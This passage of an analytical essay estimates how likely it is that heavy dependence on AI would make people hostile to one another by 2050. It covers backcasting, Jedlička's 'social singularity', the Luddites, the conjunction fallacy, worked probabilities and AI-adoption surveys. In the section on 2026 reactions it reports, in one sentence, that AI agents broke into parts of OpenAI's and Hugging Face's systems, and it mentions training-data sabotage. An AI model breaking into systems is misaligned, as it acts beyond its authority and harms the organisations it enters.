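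| 2035 | Many workers have lost income to AI and got nothing in return. Politicians win votes by blaming another group. | Governments tax the gains and compensate the losers. |
| 2030 | All three services use AI every day. Hospitals buy from one supplier and let spare staff go. | Buyers insist on a second supplier and on regular days of working without AI. |

*Building Bridges from the Present to Desired Futures*, from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, describes backcasting as a way to identify strategic choices and windows of opportunity. The windows in the table close at different times. If training a specialist takes ten years, a government would have to start by 2040 to have anyone ready by 2050. Acting in 2030 is much cheaper because the staff are still there. In the cross-impact example, the choice in 2035 mattered most because a society that shared the gains before anything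 else changed stayed peaceful.

Every choice also needs somebody with a reason to make it. The invented clinic saved money by dismissing its spare readers, so its manager won't keep them in 2030 unless a health ministry requires or pays for them. Blog of the APA treats the main work of backcasting as finding out which incentives would move families, firms, the media and governments, since the same incentive won't suit all of them.

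A backcast begins with an assumed outcome, so reaching that outcome is no evidence that the path is likely. Writers may also treat convenient conditions as necessary ones. They can check for this by removing each condition and asking whether the outcome could still happen. For example, hostility could rise without any politician blaming migrants if regions fought over hospital capacity. A country with five suppliers could still be crippled if all five ran on the same data centres.

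### Jedlička's case against smooth paths

In the table, things get steadily worse, and at each date people miss the chance to change course. Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that a society is implausibly passive if it follows such a path. He mainly criticizes the account of gradual disempowerment by Kulveit and colleagues and a 2025 scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms from AI pile up until society collapses.

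Jedlička's central complaint is that both accounts contain only reinforcing feedback loops. A reinforcing loop pushes a trend further, as when a clinic cuts its spare readers and then needs its machine more. He finds no balancing loops, which push back against a trend, as when an outage leads the clinic to hire readers again. Sahoo's equation also lacks a balancing loop, since people's capacity to challenge AI can fall in it but never grow. Jedlička attributes the omission to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adjust.

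He also objects that the people in these scenarios are onlookers. Real people interpret what is happening to them and act on that interpretation, even if it is mistaken. When customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička thinks whom the public blames for a round of layoffs matters more than whether AI caused them. This fits the experiments in which worry about automation turned into harsher treatment of immigrants. People who share an interpretation can also organise. Marx predicted conflict between workers and owners, and movements that adopted his theory helped to produce it. Jedlička argues that an account without such conflict is incomplete, because it has accompanied most large technological changes.

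Countries would also take different paths. Jedlička suggests that the European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, may absorb job losses better than the United States, while the Chinese government can control both deployment and public debate more tightly. The claim about 2050 requires more than half of the OECD countries to qualify, and many of them belong to the EU, so the claim could be false even if the United States followed the hostile path to the end.

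People may divide over AI in their private lives. Jedlička cites an experiment in which children bonded with robots within days and turned to them for comfort while separated from their mothers. He expects some people to come to prefer the company of robots. Others may resist AI because they feel it is limiting their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance.

Jedlička is a little hard on Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer that the institutions people might turn to would all be under pressure at once. That explains why resistance might fail, but it leaves out how the fight would affect relations between the people on each side.

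His criticism complicates the claim about 2050. Resistance slows the growth of dependence, so a scenario that allows for it is less likely to end in a fully dependent society, but resistance also creates hostility. To end in both dependence and hostility, the scenario needs resistance that is strong enough to divide people but too weak to preserve the fallbacks.

### Those who depend and those who lose

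Jedlička himself pictures a conflict between two blocs. One is made up of people whose livelihood depends on AI, such as employees of AI companies, service firms and infrastructure providers, together with the entrepreneurs. He calls them "AI-loyalists" and expects them to have money, political power and perhaps an ideology. The other is a resistance movement of people who have lost jobs or control over their lives and see the loyalists as their opponents. He expects this division only in some societies, and only if redistribution, protected jobs or similar measures don't prevent it.

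On this account, dependence and rivalry can start with the same event. When an AI system takes over a hospital's billing, the technicians who run it come to depend on it for their living, and the billing clerks lose their jobs.

Suppose a technician would lose £30,000 a year in pay if AI systems disappeared, and a former clerk would get back £10,000 in wages. Losing the services that AI provides would also cost each of them £2,000 a year while hospitals and shops keep their fallbacks, and £15,000 once the fallbacks have gone.

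| Yearly gain or loss if AI disappears | With fallbacks | Without fallbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Technician | −£32,000 | −£45,000 |
| Former clerk | +£8,000 | −£5,000 |

With fallbacks in place, the clerk would gain if the machines stopped, and the technician has a strong reason to oppose her. Once dependence has grown and the fallbacks are gone, even the clerk would lose if the machines stopped, though she still earns £10,000 less than she used to. She may give up on stopping them and demand a share of the income they generate. She may also become resigned, or hate the technician.

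This makes the causal part of the claim hard to judge. Most of the clerk's anger comes from lost wages, which would count as a rival explanation. Dependence accounts only for what it adds, such as her frustration at being unable to do without the system that replaced her. The technician's dependence on her salary is a different kind of dependence, because the claim measures dependence by the loss of services. A society could therefore contain both of Jedlička's blocs and meet the first two conditions but not the third.

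### Machine-breaking in England

Jedlička's main historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing riots, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines from 1830. He says their direct impact was often short-lived.

The machine breakers did win some concessions. In Nottinghamshire, where the Luddites attacked a type of knitting frame that was already two centuries old, some employers agreed to pay more. In 1830 many farmers raised wages and put their threshing machines away. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whom Jedlička cites, concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, so the 1830 riots had a longer effect than Jedlička's summary suggests.

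The government ended both movements by force. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent thousands of soldiers into the textile districts. The authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. After the Swing riots, they hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Mechanisation continued in both industries.

These cases support Jedlička's main point, since people did not watch in silence, but they are poor evidence that dependence causes hostility. England in 1812 could have managed without the new machines, because the people breaking them still knew how to do the work. It belongs in the low-dependence, high-hostility cell of the first table. Lost income drove the violence.

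For the same reason, nobody should expect the machine-breaking of 1830 to repeat exactly in 2050. A labourer who burned a threshing machine then got his winter work back, but someone who wrecked a data centre in a society without fallbacks might cut off services that his own family's hospital needs.

### When refusal stops working

Kulveit and colleagues reply to the argument from history by saying that rioters and strikers had some power because employers and the state needed them, and that their refusal would matter much less to the powerful once AI did the work. They add that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it puts any pressure on the government.

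In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), workshop participants discussed what would happen if staff refused to deal with AI copies of their managers. Several expected their employer to replace anyone who refused, but one thought that workers in industries short of talent would refuse successfully. Jedlička points out that many of the people AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. This advantage lasts only as long as their skills are scarce.

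*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It draws a comparison to oil states, claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich. Their governments spend oil money on citizens who have little political power, so a state that doesn't need its people may still support them financially. The result could be a society where people depend on the state and have little say, but where there isn't much hostility.

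English history also counts somewhat against the reply. In 1830 farmers still needed labourers and the state still needed soldiers, but the soldiers obeyed, so being needed was evidently not enough. Most of the rioters could not vote, whereas their counterparts in today's rich democracies can, but it is hard to know how much the vote would help people whose labour nobody needed.

The two sides may be describing different decades. Resistance could be strong in the early 2030s, while employers and governments still need people, and weak by the late 2040s. In that case, the hostile path includes an early struggle that the resistance loses. Society then becomes dependent on machines, and the bitterness from the struggle remains.

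### A break that comes from expectation

People who expect AI to take away their leverage might also act before it does. Jedlička builds his most original idea, the "social singularity", on this possibility. He defines it as a break in social life that people bring about because they expect the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI advances so fast that it transforms society. The response has to be powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest or regulatory delay doesn't count.

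Such a break could come years before the technology, or the technology might never arrive, since a prediction can alarm enough people that they prevent it from coming true. Jedlička doesn't claim to know how the break would end. It might or might not stop AI development. A government might crush it and entrench the existing order for decades.

Expectations can also speed up AI development. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare one text each from people who fear that AI will destroy humanity, people who want to accelerate AI, and critics who focus on present harms. They argue that all three outlooks treat the future as more settled than it is, which narrows the policies that seem possible. They also cite research on national AI strategies that describes a cycle in which promises attract investment and investors then need the promises to come true. Comparing the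 three texts does not establish how much they influenced governments.

The timing of a social singularity would be very hard to predict. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, whom Jedlička cites, explained why in 1978 with a simple model of a crowd. Each of 100 people in a square will riot once enough others have started. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon all 100 are rioting. If only the second person were different, and needed two others instead of one, the first person would start and nobody would join, even though an opinion poll would find the two crowds almost identical.

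A scenario writer therefore can't work out the date of such a break from trends in public opinion. It makes more sense to write one path with the break and another without it. Jedlička offers no procedure for this, and he acknowledges that his paper doesn't turn its mechanisms into a systematic method for building scenarios.

### Reactions in 2026

People have already begun to react. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data, and the 2023 strike by American screenwriters. More than 300 people marched in London in February 2026 to demand a pause in the development of advanced AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Hundreds marched again after AI agents broke into parts of the systems of the AI companies OpenAI and Hugging Face in July. Some of the marchers feared a superintelligence that nobody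 had yet built, so they were clearly reacting partly to what they expected to happen.

The protests were small. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that about two dozen people joined the September rally. On 19 November, when the AI company Anthropic listed its shares, about 30 people protested in New York, where police made several arrests, and roughly three times as many protested in San Francisco, according to *Protests in New York and San Francisco Coincide with Anthropic's Huge Offering* (Elbadil, 2026). The article, which is in Arabic, also reports that the company raised about $81 billion that week, so investors' expectations had far more effect than protesters' did, at least on that day.

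Some of the San Francisco protesters wanted a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. Africanews' *US: Protesters demand human control over AI after Anthropic's IPO* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will face tougher scrutiny in 2027 from a Congress led by Democrats. Voters had many reasons to elect that Congress, so the result doesn't show that they rejected AI.

Schools provide better evidence that a reaction can change how people use AI. Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026) reports that on Election Day in November, Google announced it would switch off its AI tools for school systems unless administrators chose to turn them on. New York City imposed a one-year moratorium on generative AI for many elementary and middle school pupils, and Los Angeles restricted it widely. Parents, pupils and teachers held rallies in seven cities just over a week after Google's announcement,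 so the rallies can't have caused it, though earlier campaigning may have helped. These are the balancing loops that Jedlička finds missing from gradual scenarios, but they are local and mostly reversible, and fall well short of a social singularity.

These events show little sign of ordinary people turning on one another. The protesters targeted companies and governments, and in New York a few construction workers cheered the school rally from across the street. The protest at Anthropic's listing may be a better warning of how that could change, because some of the demonstrators also opposed wars and immigration enforcement. If opinions about AI become part of existing party loyalties, people who already dislike each other will have another reason for their dislike.

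The school dispute also shows dependence on a small scale. Many districts bought cheap Google laptops in a hurry during the pandemic and built their assignments and announcements around Google's software. Google now counts its search engine among its AI tools, so New York's moratorium would leave schools without Google Search, according to Mother Jones. One protester's sign called school librarians the best search engines, but schools can fall back on librarians only if they still employ them. A hospital signing an AI contract in 2030 could avoid the same problem by making sure it can switch off one function without losing the rest.

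## Estimating how likely the scenario is

A path to 2050 with dates, suppliers and election results is easier to believe than a bare statement about the end state. It is also less likely to come true, because every added detail is one more thing that has to happen.

### Why detail misleads

Two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how easily people break this rule, even when forecasting is their job. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was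 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

Forecasters who saw the longer story, an invasion and a suspension, gave it more than three times the probability that others gave a suspension, although a suspension could also have followed from a spy scandal or a crisis elsewhere. The forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each forecaster saw only one of the two statements, so nobody could have read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion".

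People are more likely to rate two things together as more probable than one of them alone when one seems to cause the other. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a different man, and so could not explain the heart attack, only 29% of another group made this error. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge the probability of an effect given its cause, and that this higher probability raises their estimate for the two together.

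Readers can easily make the same mistake with the scenario of dependence and hostility. They picture a society that can't manage without machines and ask whether its people would turn on each other, but forget to allow for the chance that the society never becomes so dependent.

A path with several steps can be much less likely than any one of them. Suppose it needs four things to happen: hospitals settle on one supplier, governments don't compensate those who lose out, nobody trains reserve staff, and politicians win votes by blaming a minority. If each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole path has a chance of $0.7^4$, or 24%. Two more steps at 70% each lower that to 12%.

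The end state is more probable than any single path to it, since other paths may lead there too. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios also distort this estimate, because they make an outcome that needs a chain of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways. A hospital's software could fail because of a flood, a bug, a price dispute or a war. Someone who writes a vivid story about the price dispute may overestimate how likely that story is and still underestimate the overall risk of failure.

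### A worked estimate

People make fewer of these errors when they count cases instead of judging probabilities, so it helps to imagine 100 possible versions of 2050. In this invented example, lasting dependence has a probability of 0.5, so it occurs in 50 of the 100 versions. Hostility has a probability of 0.4 where there is dependence and 0.3 where there isn't, so it occurs in 20 of the 50 versions with dependence and 15 of the 50 without.

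The joint outcome, dependence with hostility, therefore has a probability of 20%, and hostility of any origin has a probability of 35%. If the dependent futures had been hostile only as often as the others, there would have been 15 of them instead of 20. At most 5 of the 35 points are therefore due to dependence. Even those 5 may have another cause, such as job losses that increase both dependence and hostility. (The "at most" assumes that nothing hides part of the effect. If dependent societies also tended to be richer, and wealth made people friendlier, the true effect could be larger than the gap.)

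In symbols, with $D$ for dependence and $H$ for hostility, the number of points that dependence could explain is

$$P(D)\,\left[P(H \mid D) - P(H \mid \text{not } D)\right].$$

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Dependence and hostility | All hostility | Most that dependence could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 35% | 5 points |
| Dependence 0.3 instead of 0.5 | 12% | 33% | 3 points |
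| Dependence 0.8 | 32% | 38% | 8 points |
| Hostility with dependence 0.3 instead of 0.4 | 15% | 30% | 0 |
| Hostility with dependence 0.6 | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| Hostility without dependence 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 20% | 25% | 15 points |
| Hostility without dependence 0.4 | 20% | 40% | 0 |

In the last two rows, the joint outcome stays at 20%, but the part that dependence could explain falls from 15 percentage points to zero. A forecast of a 20% chance of a dependent and hostile society therefore doesn't show whether dependence does any harm. Readers also need the forecaster's estimate of how likely hostility is in a society that kept its fallbacks. Scenario writers rarely describe that society.

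The claim about 2050 also requires dependence to account for at least a third of the rise in hostility, and the 5 points don't measure that. Suppose hostility rises by 16 points in one future and dependence causes 2 of them. Dependence pushed that future over the 15-point line but caused only an eighth of the rise. In another future, hostility rises by 30 points and dependence causes 10. That future would have been hostile without dependence, yet it meets the causal condition. The forecaster therefore also needs to estimate the share of the 20 dependent and hostile futures in which the causal condition holds. The whole claim has a probability of 2% if that share is a tenth, 5% if it is a quarter, and 10% if it is a half.

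The estimate depends most on that share, which is also the input researchers know least about, because the experiments on AI and social behaviour give little guidance on it.

### What surveys of experts measure

Readers who find these inputs arbitrary may prefer estimates from experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies take cost-effective precautions.

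Two of the 24 risks, overreliance and loss of human agency, come close to machine dependence. The study describes overreliance as trusting or relying on AI in ways that lead to emotional or material dependence, and adds that it can weaken social ties. Loss of human agency covers people who delegate key decisions to AI and end up disempowered, "cognitively enfeebled", or unable to shape their own lives.

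Overreliance ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find risks outside their own field more striking, or that experts care about harms the severity scale doesn't capture. The time limit may also matter. One expert described overreliance as a silent, self-reinforcing process that is very hard to reverse once institutions have adopted it, which could do most of its damage after 2030. Another chose loss of agency as a top concern because the best chance of preventing the worst outcomes might fall within the five years, even if the outcomes came later.

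For both risks, as for the other 22, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 was at least 5% even with precautions. It would be tempting to extend this to 2050. A 5% chance in each of five successive five-year periods, if the periods were independent, would add up to $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. There are several reasons not to do it:

- "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. An outage that cost $100 billion would count even if services were back within a week and strangers helped one another through it.
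- Nobody rated dependence and hostility together. The risk closest to hostility, loss of consensus reality, concerns personalised misinformation that weakens social cohesion, and it was a separate item on the list.
- Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as averages of belief, not calibrated frequencies. They chose specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts and have no track record as forecasters.
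- Nothing in the study implies that the risk stays the same in each five-year period. It could rise as AI spreads or fall as people learn to handle it.

The number of experts rating each risk also varied, from 34 to 163, because people rated only the risks they knew about. That makes sense for judging a technical danger, but it weakens the ranking, because different people rated different risks.

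*Being Human in 2035* (Anderson and Rainie, 2025) reports an Elon University survey on how AI would change 12 human traits within a decade. The university invited more than 2,000 technology experts, and 301 answered at least part of the survey between December 2024 and February 2025. They expected mostly negative change in nine traits. Several of these relate to dependence, such as people's sense of agency and confidence in their own abilities, while others concern how people treat each other, including empathy and trust in shared values. The experts expected mostly positive change in curiosity, decision-making and creativity.

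In all, 61% expected deep or revolutionary change. But half expected the overall effect on being human to be about equally for better and worse, while 23% expected it to be mostly for the worse and 16% mostly for the better.

One respondent, the Stanford psychologist Russell Poldrack, came close to proposing a link between dependence and violence. He expects people to think less as AI reasons for them, and expertise to lose its standing as a human value. He hopes that empathy will take its place, but worries that people will instead prize the body, and that physical feats and violence will become central to what it means to be human. He states this worry in a single sentence and gives no probability that a forecaster could use.

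The percentages in the canvass don't give a probability for the scenario either. Half of the respondents expected more harm than good to people's capacity for deep thought, but each of them could have been 51% sure or 99% sure. Anderson and Rainie call their canvass nonscientific because the sample wasn't random, and its forecasts extend only to 2035. The questions also set no threshold for a change "mostly for the worse", so nobody could later determine whether empathy had declined enough to qualify. Even a clear fall in empathy could show up as indifference or withdrawal instead of hostility.

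### How much depends on when advanced AI arrives

Forecasts of AI progress seem more promising, because the probability of lasting dependence by 2050 should depend on how soon AI can do most skilled work. These forecasts differ by decades, though part of the gap comes from differences in their definitions.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Under the survey's demanding definition, artificial general intelligence must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record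 of prediction.

The condition is easy to overlook. A reader who sees "median 2050" may conclude that the experts think such AI is as likely as not by then. Multiplying the two figures gives about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. (Medians from a panel don't multiply exactly, so this is only a rough guide.)

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, focuses on an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", which is an AI system that could replace an AI company's entire programming staff. The group's forecasters have put its arrival around 2030, give or take a few years. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete is doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. An automated coder could exist long before AI outperforms good lawyers and accountants, so both forecasts could be right. But the group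 expects automated coders to speed up AI research, so it expects the later milestones much sooner than the panel does.

An invented calculation shows why the difference between an early and a late view matters. The early view loosely follows the AI Futures Project, and the late view matches the panel's rough estimate of 40% by 2050.

| When AI outperforms nearly all professionals | Chance of lasting dependence by 2050 | Early view | Late view |
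|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 80% | 70% | 10% |
| 2036 to 2050 | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Not by 2050 | 30% | 10% | 60% |

On the early view, the probability of dependence is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 69%. On the late view it is 41%. If the probability of hostility given dependence is still 0.4, the probability of both is 28% on the early view and 16% on the late one. The gap is smaller than the disagreement over dates might suggest, because services can become dependent on much more modest AI, such as the scan-reading machine in the invented clinic.

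Early arrival might also make people more hostile for other reasons, such as sudden job losses. Suppose it adds 0.2 to the probability of hostility, with or without dependence. The probability of the joint outcome on the early view then rises from 28% to 41%, but dependence could still explain at most about 7 points of it. Shorter timelines can therefore make the joint outcome much more likely without increasing dependence's contribution to it.

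### The record of forecasts over decades

Few researchers have scored social forecasts over periods as long as the one to 2050, because most forecasters either give no probabilities or are no longer around when the date arrives. An exception is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), which scored predictions made by specialists and generalists in 1988 and 1997 against what happened. The forecasters had given probabilities, over periods of 5, 10 and 25 years, for which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which would see their borders change.

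Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster as forecasts reached further ahead. This suggests first testing whether specialists can predict hostility three or five years ahead. If they can't, their views on 2050 deserve little extra weight. The researchers had also deliberately chosen things that change slowly and rarely, which made them easier to forecast. Dependence may also change slowly, since hospitals take years to shed staff and replace equipment, but hostility can jump after a single election or massacre.

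The best-known forecast of social conflict turned out broadly right. In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, Peter Turchin, who models history mathematically, predicted growing political instability in the United States and western Europe over the following decade. He cited stagnating wages, too many ambitious people competing for too few elite positions, and weakening state finances. To assess the prediction, Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, counted events such as anti-government demonstrations and riots in an international data archive. They found that both had risen sharply in the United States, Britain and several other western European countries.

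Turchin assessed his own forecast, although he used data that other people had collected. He predicted "growing instability" without giving a threshold or a probability, so the result can't show whether he would be right 60% or 90% of the time. Instability did rise, but this doesn't confirm his explanation, because social media or the financial crisis could have caused the same rise. His list of causes is the most useful part for a scenario of dependence, because it doesn't include an inability to manage without machines. If his explanation is right, hostility can grow a good deal without dependence, which raises the third input in the worked estimate and leaves less of the hostility for dependence to explain.

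*The Limits to Growth* (1972) covered a much longer period. It used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution to produce several scenarios up to 2100, some of which ended in collapse. Graham Turner, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared three of these scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 in *A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality* (2008). The data most closely matched the "standard run", in which the world economy collapses during the 21st century.

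Gaya Herrington repeated the exercise with newer data and four scenarios in *Update to limits to growth* (2021). The two that fitted best were one with more natural resources than the standard run, which ends in collapse from pollution, and one with rapid technical progress, which ends in a milder decline. The standard run was no longer among the top two, but she noted that the differences between the scenarios were often still small.

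Both checks measured how closely the curves had followed the data so far, and for most of that time every scenario showed growth, so a good fit is weak evidence about a later collapse. Anyone who checks the scenario of dependence and hostility in 2035 will have the same problem, because rising use of AI will fit the peaceful paths just as well as the hostile one.

### When to give a range and when to refuse a number

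A forecaster should publish the inputs along with the answer, so that a reader who disagrees with "5%" can say which of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25 is wrong. The second and third probabilities must be conditional on the steps before them. Multiplying the overall probability of dependence by the overall probability of hostility would assume that the two are unrelated, which is one of the points in dispute.

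Estimates should start from past rates of change where these are known. In the US General Social Survey, the share of people who said that most others can be trusted fell from about 46% in 1972 to about 34% in 2018, a drop of about 12 points in 46 years. The claim about 2050 requires hostility to rise 15 points in as little as 22 years. The two measures differ, and a combined measure of distrust and dislike could rise quickly if people who were already distrustful came to loathe another group. But anyone who gives this rise a high probability should explain why hostility would grow faster than distrust did.

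Uncertainty about the inputs produces a wide range of estimates. Suppose dependence lies between 0.3 and 0.7, hostility given dependence between 0.2 and 0.6, and the share that meets the causal condition between 0.1 and 0.5. The claim's probability is then 0.6% with every input at its lowest and 21% with every input at its highest. Either extreme would require all three inputs to be wrong in the same direction. If the inputs vary independently and evenly within their ranges, 90% of results fall between about 2% and 12%. This narrower range is justified only if the errors are independent, and a forecaster who is pessimistic about one input may well be pessimistic about all three.

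The number of consistent scenarios should never affect the estimate of how likely a scenario is. If three combinations pass a consistency check, that doesn't mean each has a one-in-three chance.

A probability has no meaning if nobody has defined the event, as with "people become enemies". Even for a defined event, a forecaster should decline to give one when the range is so wide that it would support every choice under discussion, or when the result depends almost entirely on one input for which there is no evidence. The causal condition is close to that point today. A forecaster can still give separate ranges for dependence and hostility, explain why the causal condition has none, and set a date to revisit it with new observations.

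Many decisions don't need a forecast of the whole claim. The invented clinic pays £200,000 a year for its spare readers, and a serious failure without them would cost £5 million in lost fees and harm to patients. The readers are worth their pay if the chance of such a failure is above 4% a year, since 4% of £5 million is £200,000. A health ministry can therefore judge whether the risk is above 4% without deciding whether people will hate one another in 2050.

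## Measuring whether the world is moving toward it

Any estimate for 2050 needs revising as new observations come in. Figures on AI use are plentiful but measure dependence poorly, and much of the best data on hostility comes from surveys that began decades before chatbots. Evidence on dependence has to stay separate from evidence on hostility until someone finds a way to test whether one trend affects the other.

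### How many people and firms use AI

- Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The share was 28.8% in the global North and 16.2% in the global South.
- ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and over 100 million people pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).
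- Between 17% and 20% of US firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and 20–23% expected to do so within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).
- In the European Union, 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. The figures appear in a Croatian article, Bug's *20 % poduzeća u EU koristi AI tehnologije*.
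- In Finland, 55% of firms used AI in spring 2026, a rise of 17 percentage points in a year, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

The first two figures are hard to reconcile, because 18.8% of the roughly 5.3 billion people of working age is about 1 billion, fewer than the weekly users of ChatGPT alone. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product during the period, extrapolating from data on Microsoft's own products. OpenAI's figure is several months newer, includes users of other ages and may count a person with two accounts twice.

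Surveys of the United States differ even more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used the Census Bureau's survey, and *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared it with surveys of individuals and executives. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) published a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries, which @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) summarises in Japanese. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of people who had completed the bank's programme for small businesses.

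| Source | What it counts | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues | US firms, each counted once | 18% |
| Bonney and colleagues | US firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Allen | Individuals who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| @IT | US firms in the NBER survey | 78% |
| The Tribune | Small firms from the Goldman Sachs programme | 86% |

Large firms use AI more, which explains the jump from 18% to 32% in the abstract of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). Workers may also use a chatbot without telling their employer. Only about 10% of the firms the Census Bureau contacted replied, and the Goldman Sachs sample consists of owners who chose to take a business course, so neither sample perfectly represents American firms.

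The trend is also uncertain. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* cites a survey in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June 2025 to 37% in September. The rise in Finland points the other way. The Census figures can't resolve this because in November 2025 the bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A chart joining the two series would show a jump partly due to the new wording.

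### Why heavy use is not yet dependence

Most firms that use AI could probably keep working without it. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms using AI used it in only one to three business functions, such as marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks, and of the firms that had replaced some tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

In the NBER survey, over 90% of firms reported that AI had not affected their employment in the previous three years, so most of the people who did the work before AI should still be there. On average, executives thought AI had raised sales per employee by 0.29%. If losing AI merely undid that gain, the average firm would lose about 0.3% of its sales, while the claim about 2050 requires a loss of 40% of output. The true loss on the first day would be larger, since staff would need time to change how they work. The survey also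 ended in January 2026, before OpenAI introduced agents that act without a prompt. Even so, dependence would have to grow enormously to reach the 40% threshold.

*How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (Texas Border Business, 2026) reports a US Chamber of Commerce survey in which 78% of small businesses that use AI said that limiting access to it would slow their growth. Slower growth is much less serious than a hospital being unable to treat patients, and owners who oppose regulation have a reason to agree that limits would hurt them.

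Counting mistakes doesn't measure dependence either. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as accepting wrong output or delegating when one shouldn't, and overdependence as a lasting habit of using AI in place of one's own judgement. A lawyer who submits a court case invented by AI has relied on it too much, but he could still have looked the case up himself. The researchers used language models to search 1,339 reported AI incidents for overreliance. The number of such incidents grew as AI spread, but their share of all reported incidents did not rise comparably.

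### Whether organisations practise working without AI

Several surveys cover recovery plans, but restoring a system is different from managing without it. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) reports that 32% of organisations tested their recovery plans monthly, and 52% of IT and security leaders doubted that the plans covered AI agents. In Databarracks' *Data Health Check 2026* (2026), 76% of organisations believed they had become more resilient in the past year, though Databarracks warns that testing doesn't always support this confidence. Databarracks and the company behind the other survey both sell recovery services, so they benefit if customers worry.

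To measure its dependence on AI, a hospital would have to turn the AI off for a day and count the patients it treats. Testing data recovery wouldn't be enough, because the hospital could restore all its data within an hour and still have nobody who can read a scan. Many organisations would struggle to list what to turn off, because a third don't require staff to disclose when they have used AI, according to ISACA, an association for IT professionals. Banks have a stronger reason to prepare, because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required them since January 2025 to plan how they would leave a supplier that supports a critical function.

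### What real failures have cost

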